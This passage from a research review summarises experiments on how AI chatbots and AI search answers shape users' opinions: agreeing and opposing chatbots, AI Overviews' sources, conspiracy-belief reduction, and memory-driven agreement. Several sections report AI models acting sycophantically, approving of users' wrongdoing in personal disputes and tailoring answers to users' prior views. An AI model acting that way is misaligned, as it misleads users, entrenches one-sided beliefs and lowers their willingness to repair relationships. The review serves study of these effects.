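| People | 40 | 75 | 73 | 75 |
| Query bias | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Same measure for sentences in the essay | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Shift towards prior view (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with the article that fitted the prior view (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |

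People put more of their own opinion into questions for the neutral chatbot than into searches. At about 3.5 queries per person, a bias of 15.6% is roughly half a query. But the chatbot users' opinions did not change, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of search engine users. Only their ratings of the two articles showed any sign of stronger views. Search engine users had opened an average of 3.3 opposing documents, which may have made the opposing article seem more reasonable to them.

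With the search engine, bias may also have shifted from people's queries to their clicks. A few keywords leave little room to express an opinion, but people can still choose which results to open. Search engine users opened 4.5 documents that fitted their view for every 3.3 that opposed it. Excluding neutral documents, that is 58% against 42%, a difference of about 15 points. This is close to the query bias with the neutral chatbot, although a click and a question are not equivalent.

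The agreeing chatbot had a larger effect, nearly tripling query bias, which suggests that each agreeable answer encouraged another loaded question. This is the clearest evidence so far that a user's bias and an assistant's bias can reinforce each other within a conversation. The opposing chatbot made essays more balanced but did not make questions noticeably less biased or change people's opinions. People noticed the opposing chatbot's slant but rated the agreeing one as hardly more biased than the neutral one.

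The comparison with the neutral chatbot is weaker than it looks, because Sharma and colleagues reused the 75 people from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning new people to all three chatbots. The 0.27-point shift in opinion also just missed statistical significance against the neutral group (p = 0.053). The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, several generations behind current models.

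A newer comparison found no such difference. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, had 194 people research a topic such as school uniforms or a ban on bottled water, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Opinions became stronger in 16.3% of chatbot users and 17.7% of search engine users, and did not change in about two-thirds of each group. The groups also did not differ in how many new arguments they could list afterwards, although the chatbot users spent nearly 50% longer on the task.

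The study had 98 people in one group and 96 in the other, so it could have missed a difference of around 10 percentage points in either direction. It also did not classify the questions people asked, so it cannot show whether chatbots still lead people to ask more loaded ones. But the two experiments had the same main result, that a neutral chatbot did not strengthen people's stated opinions more than search did.

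### What AI search puts in front of people

Many people now get AI-written answers without choosing to use a chatbot, because search engines place these answers above the links. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real Google queries to four systems: GPT-4o mini without web access, the same model with web search, Google's AI Overviews and ordinary Google results. They then checked the main patterns on a fifth system, Perplexity.

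The systems relied on quite different sources. Of the 100 sites GPT cited most when searching the web, about 40 were also among the top 100 in ordinary Google results. For AI Overviews, the figure was about 81. (Both figures are calculated from the paper's overlap scores.) Social media and forums made up 13.4% of the links in ordinary results, 8.5% of the citations in AI Overviews and 0.1% of GPT's. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3% of GPT's citations, compared with about 10% for each Google system.

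The answers also sounded more confident when the system had searched. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% less common in GPT's answers with web search than without it, and 60% less common in AI Overviews. Words expressing certainty also fell, by roughly 30% and 50%, although confident language survived according to the paper's abstract. Some of the change may be appropriate, since a system that has looked something up has less reason to hedge.

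To test how answers used their sources, Huang and colleagues split each answer into single claims and had a language model estimate how likely each source was to support each claim. The average estimate was 0.50 for GPT and 0.45 for Google's AI Overviews. Google's lower average does not necessarily mean its answers were less faithful, because they cited more sources, and each source then tends to support a smaller part of the answer. A clearer result is that pages from forums and social media supported 22 points less of an AI Overview than the other sources cited. Readers who see Reddit among the sources might therefore overestimate how much it contributed. Answers also favoured long sources over short ones, but this difference mostly disappeared when the researchers averaged over all the passages in a source instead of taking the best match.

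An "answer bubble" differs from Pariser's filter bubble because the answer depends on which system people use, not on who they are. Huang and colleagues sent every query from one place without a user history, and did not measure political slant. Their queries date from around 2018 and are mostly requests for facts. The study is evidence about exposure and cannot show that anyone's beliefs changed.

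However, readers seldom open the links that accompany an AI answer. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on ordinary links about half as often when an AI Overview appeared, and clicked on the sources inside it in only 1% of visits. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, people opened fewer than one of the chatbot's references per session. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which the summaries affected what people thought.

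### Advice from an assistant that takes the user's side

People also ask assistants about their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human advisers approved 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also selected disputes from a Reddit forum in which members had voted that the person asking was in the wrong, so the human approval rate was 0% by design. The models approved in 51% of these disputes.

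Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effect of such approval. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the other model, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.55 to 2.07 points for being right and 1.04 to 1.34 for willingness to repair.

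The sycophantic model in the third experiment approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models did, so the result is relevant to ordinary use. One possible reason for the result is that sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, as Cheng and colleagues report in the 2025 preprint. The user's account of a quarrel is already one-sided, and an answer that omits the other person does not balance it.

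Everyone in these experiments used an assistant that either supported them or did not, so the groups could have differed because the sycophantic assistant made people more certain, because the other made them less certain, or both. A third group that only thought about the conflict, without an assistant, would have separated these explanations. The experiments show that an assistant's stance affects how certain people are, but not that using an assistant leaves people more certain than using none.

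### Whether people prefer the flatterer

In the preprint's two experiments, people rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested this preference by asking 500 people to choose which system to continue with after short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging one. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic system, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

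A third study suggests that people dislike coldness more than they want extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday tasks with an ordinary assistant, an "objective" one or one of two sycophantic ones. The ordinary assistant had the highest average scores for both satisfaction and trust. The objective one scored lowest for satisfaction, at 3.76 compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one, and people also trusted it less than the ordinary one. If ordinary assistants are already agreeable, as the results from the 11 models suggest, a company may gain little by making them more so.

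People can recognise strong flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, a very large difference. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, users of the chatbot that agreed with them had much more trouble noticing its bias. Praise may be easier to spot than a selection of evidence that suits the reader, although the two studies measured different things.

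### Conversations that weaken a belief

The strongest evidence that assistants can weaken people's existing beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons, then discussed it with an AI that argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, and the change lasted at least two months. Corrections of such beliefs usually have modest effects.

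*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated this with 2,193 people, removing parts of the conversation to see which parts mattered. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after, and the study included only those who started at 50 or above. Their average was about 81. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

| What people received | Experiment | People | Average fall in belief |
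|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1 | 333 | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 1 | 127 | 11.6 |
| Answers half as long | 1 | 137 | 13.8 |
| Warning that the AI would try to change their mind | 1 | 132 | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 1 | 131 | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 1 | 129 | 3.8 |
| Full conversation | 2 | 336 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 2 | 364 | 11.8 |
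| Conversation about something else | 2 | 203 | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without it, the AI used stories and emotional appeals, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Warmth seems to have mattered little. When the researchers told the AI to inform or to be brief, it made far less effort to build rapport but changed minds about as much. So this AI's persuasiveness did not come from the qualities that make an assistant pleasant, and people might not return to an assistant that was persuasive but not pleasant.

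In the second experiment, the effect did not differ detectably between people who were nearly certain of the theory at the start and those who believed it only mildly. Among the quarter of participants who said that most people close to them shared the theory, belief still fell by 7.3 points more than in the comparison group. Belief also fell among people with little trust in AI, by an estimated 10.7 points in an analysis that included the 2024 data.

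These are large effects for a short conversation, but most people still leaned towards the theory afterwards. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 1.5% of those who had talked about something else. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences between versions smaller than 6 or 7 points, so it may have missed a smaller effect of warmth or length. Participants were also paid volunteers, and the most committed believers may never volunteer for such a study.

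### Why some conversations strengthen a view and others weaken it

The opposing chatbot in *Generative Echo Chamber?* and the one in *Just the Facts* both argued against what users believed, but only the second changed their minds. One difference is who directed the conversation. Sharma and colleagues let people ask what they liked, and the chatbot slanted its answers. Costello and colleagues first asked people for their reasons so the AI could rebut them directly. The topics also differed. Costello's chatbot could use evidence to rebut factual claims, for example by showing that a rod held out the flag on the moon, while Sharma's discussed questions that evidence cannot settle, such as whether the government ought to pay for health care.

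An assistant also has less evidence about a user's quarrel than about the moon landing. The landing has an enormous public record, but the assistant has heard only one side of the quarrel. It could ask what the other person would say, but it has no independent facts to offer. This may be why agreement seems to do the most harm in personal advice, although no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of topic.

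The length of the conversation matters less. A single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of the full conversation on conspiracy beliefs, and Cheng and colleagues found large differences after people had read only one reply. It also doesn't seem to matter much whether people think they are hearing from an AI. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, the AI label increased the influence of biased answers, but Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect of the label on people's judgements. According to Costello and colleagues, conversations in a 2025 replication lowered conspiracy beliefs by a similar amount when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

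Researchers' instructions to a model matter, as they did for Leung and Urminsky's chatbot with broad or narrow answers. But a model can be persuasive without being told to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with a model that had no such instructions still shifted opinions relative to a control group. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that after 4,088 conversations about policy, individual opinions had moved by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another, on scales from 0 to 10. Those figures count movement in either direction, including the small changes that occur whenever people answer the same question twice, so they do not show whether views became stronger or weaker.

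*AI-Supported Information Seeking* tested the effects of an answer's content and tone separately. People read AI search answers that favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the answers strongly affected attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less influenced, a pattern also found in the experiments with reordered search results.

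Evidence can therefore strengthen or weaken what people already believe. Costello and colleagues cite experiments on elections in Canada and Poland, and on political issues in Britain, in which an AI's persuasiveness also depended largely on factual claims. In *Just the Facts*, the evidence contradicted the belief. An agreeing chatbot also uses evidence when it selects facts that fit what the user already thinks, and the user has less reason to check them.

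Agreement does not always make people more partisan, though. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) compared chatbot conversations about politics that confirmed people's expectations of the parties with ones that contradicted them. Polarisation was lower after the conversations that contradicted expectations, and in some of these the other side agreed with the user. The effect of agreement may depend on whom people think they are agreeing with.

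### Assistants that remember

Nearly all these experiments used one session with an assistant that had no prior information about the user, but many assistants now keep notes from earlier conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where these notes skew an answer that should be the same for every user.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agreed more with users when given profiles built from the users' past conversations. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, perhaps because it was poor at building the profiles. Information about users did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic either.

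*Recalling Too Well* (2026) examined how the memory is made. It tested five models with three memory systems, using generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. The models went along with the misconception more often when they had notes extracted from the earlier conversation than when they had the conversation itself, and the extraction step accounted for much of the increase. A note can lose the context of a claim. For example, if a user says that coffee damages the heart and the assistant explains that the evidence is mixed, the note might say only "user believes coffee damages the heart".

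These studies measure the answers AI systems give, mostly to invented users, but not how those answers affect a reader's beliefs. They cannot show whether more agreeable answers over several months would strengthen a reader's belief or be forgotten.

No published experiment appears to have followed the same people for months while their assistant's memory grew and measured whether their views hardened. The two-month follow-up of the conspiracy experiments comes closest in length, but it tested how long the effect of a single conversation lasted. A direct test could randomly switch memory on or off for new users of the same assistant, then survey their opinions every month and record how they word their questions. If memory creates a feedback loop, users with memory on should gradually ask more loaded questions than the others, and their views should then harden.
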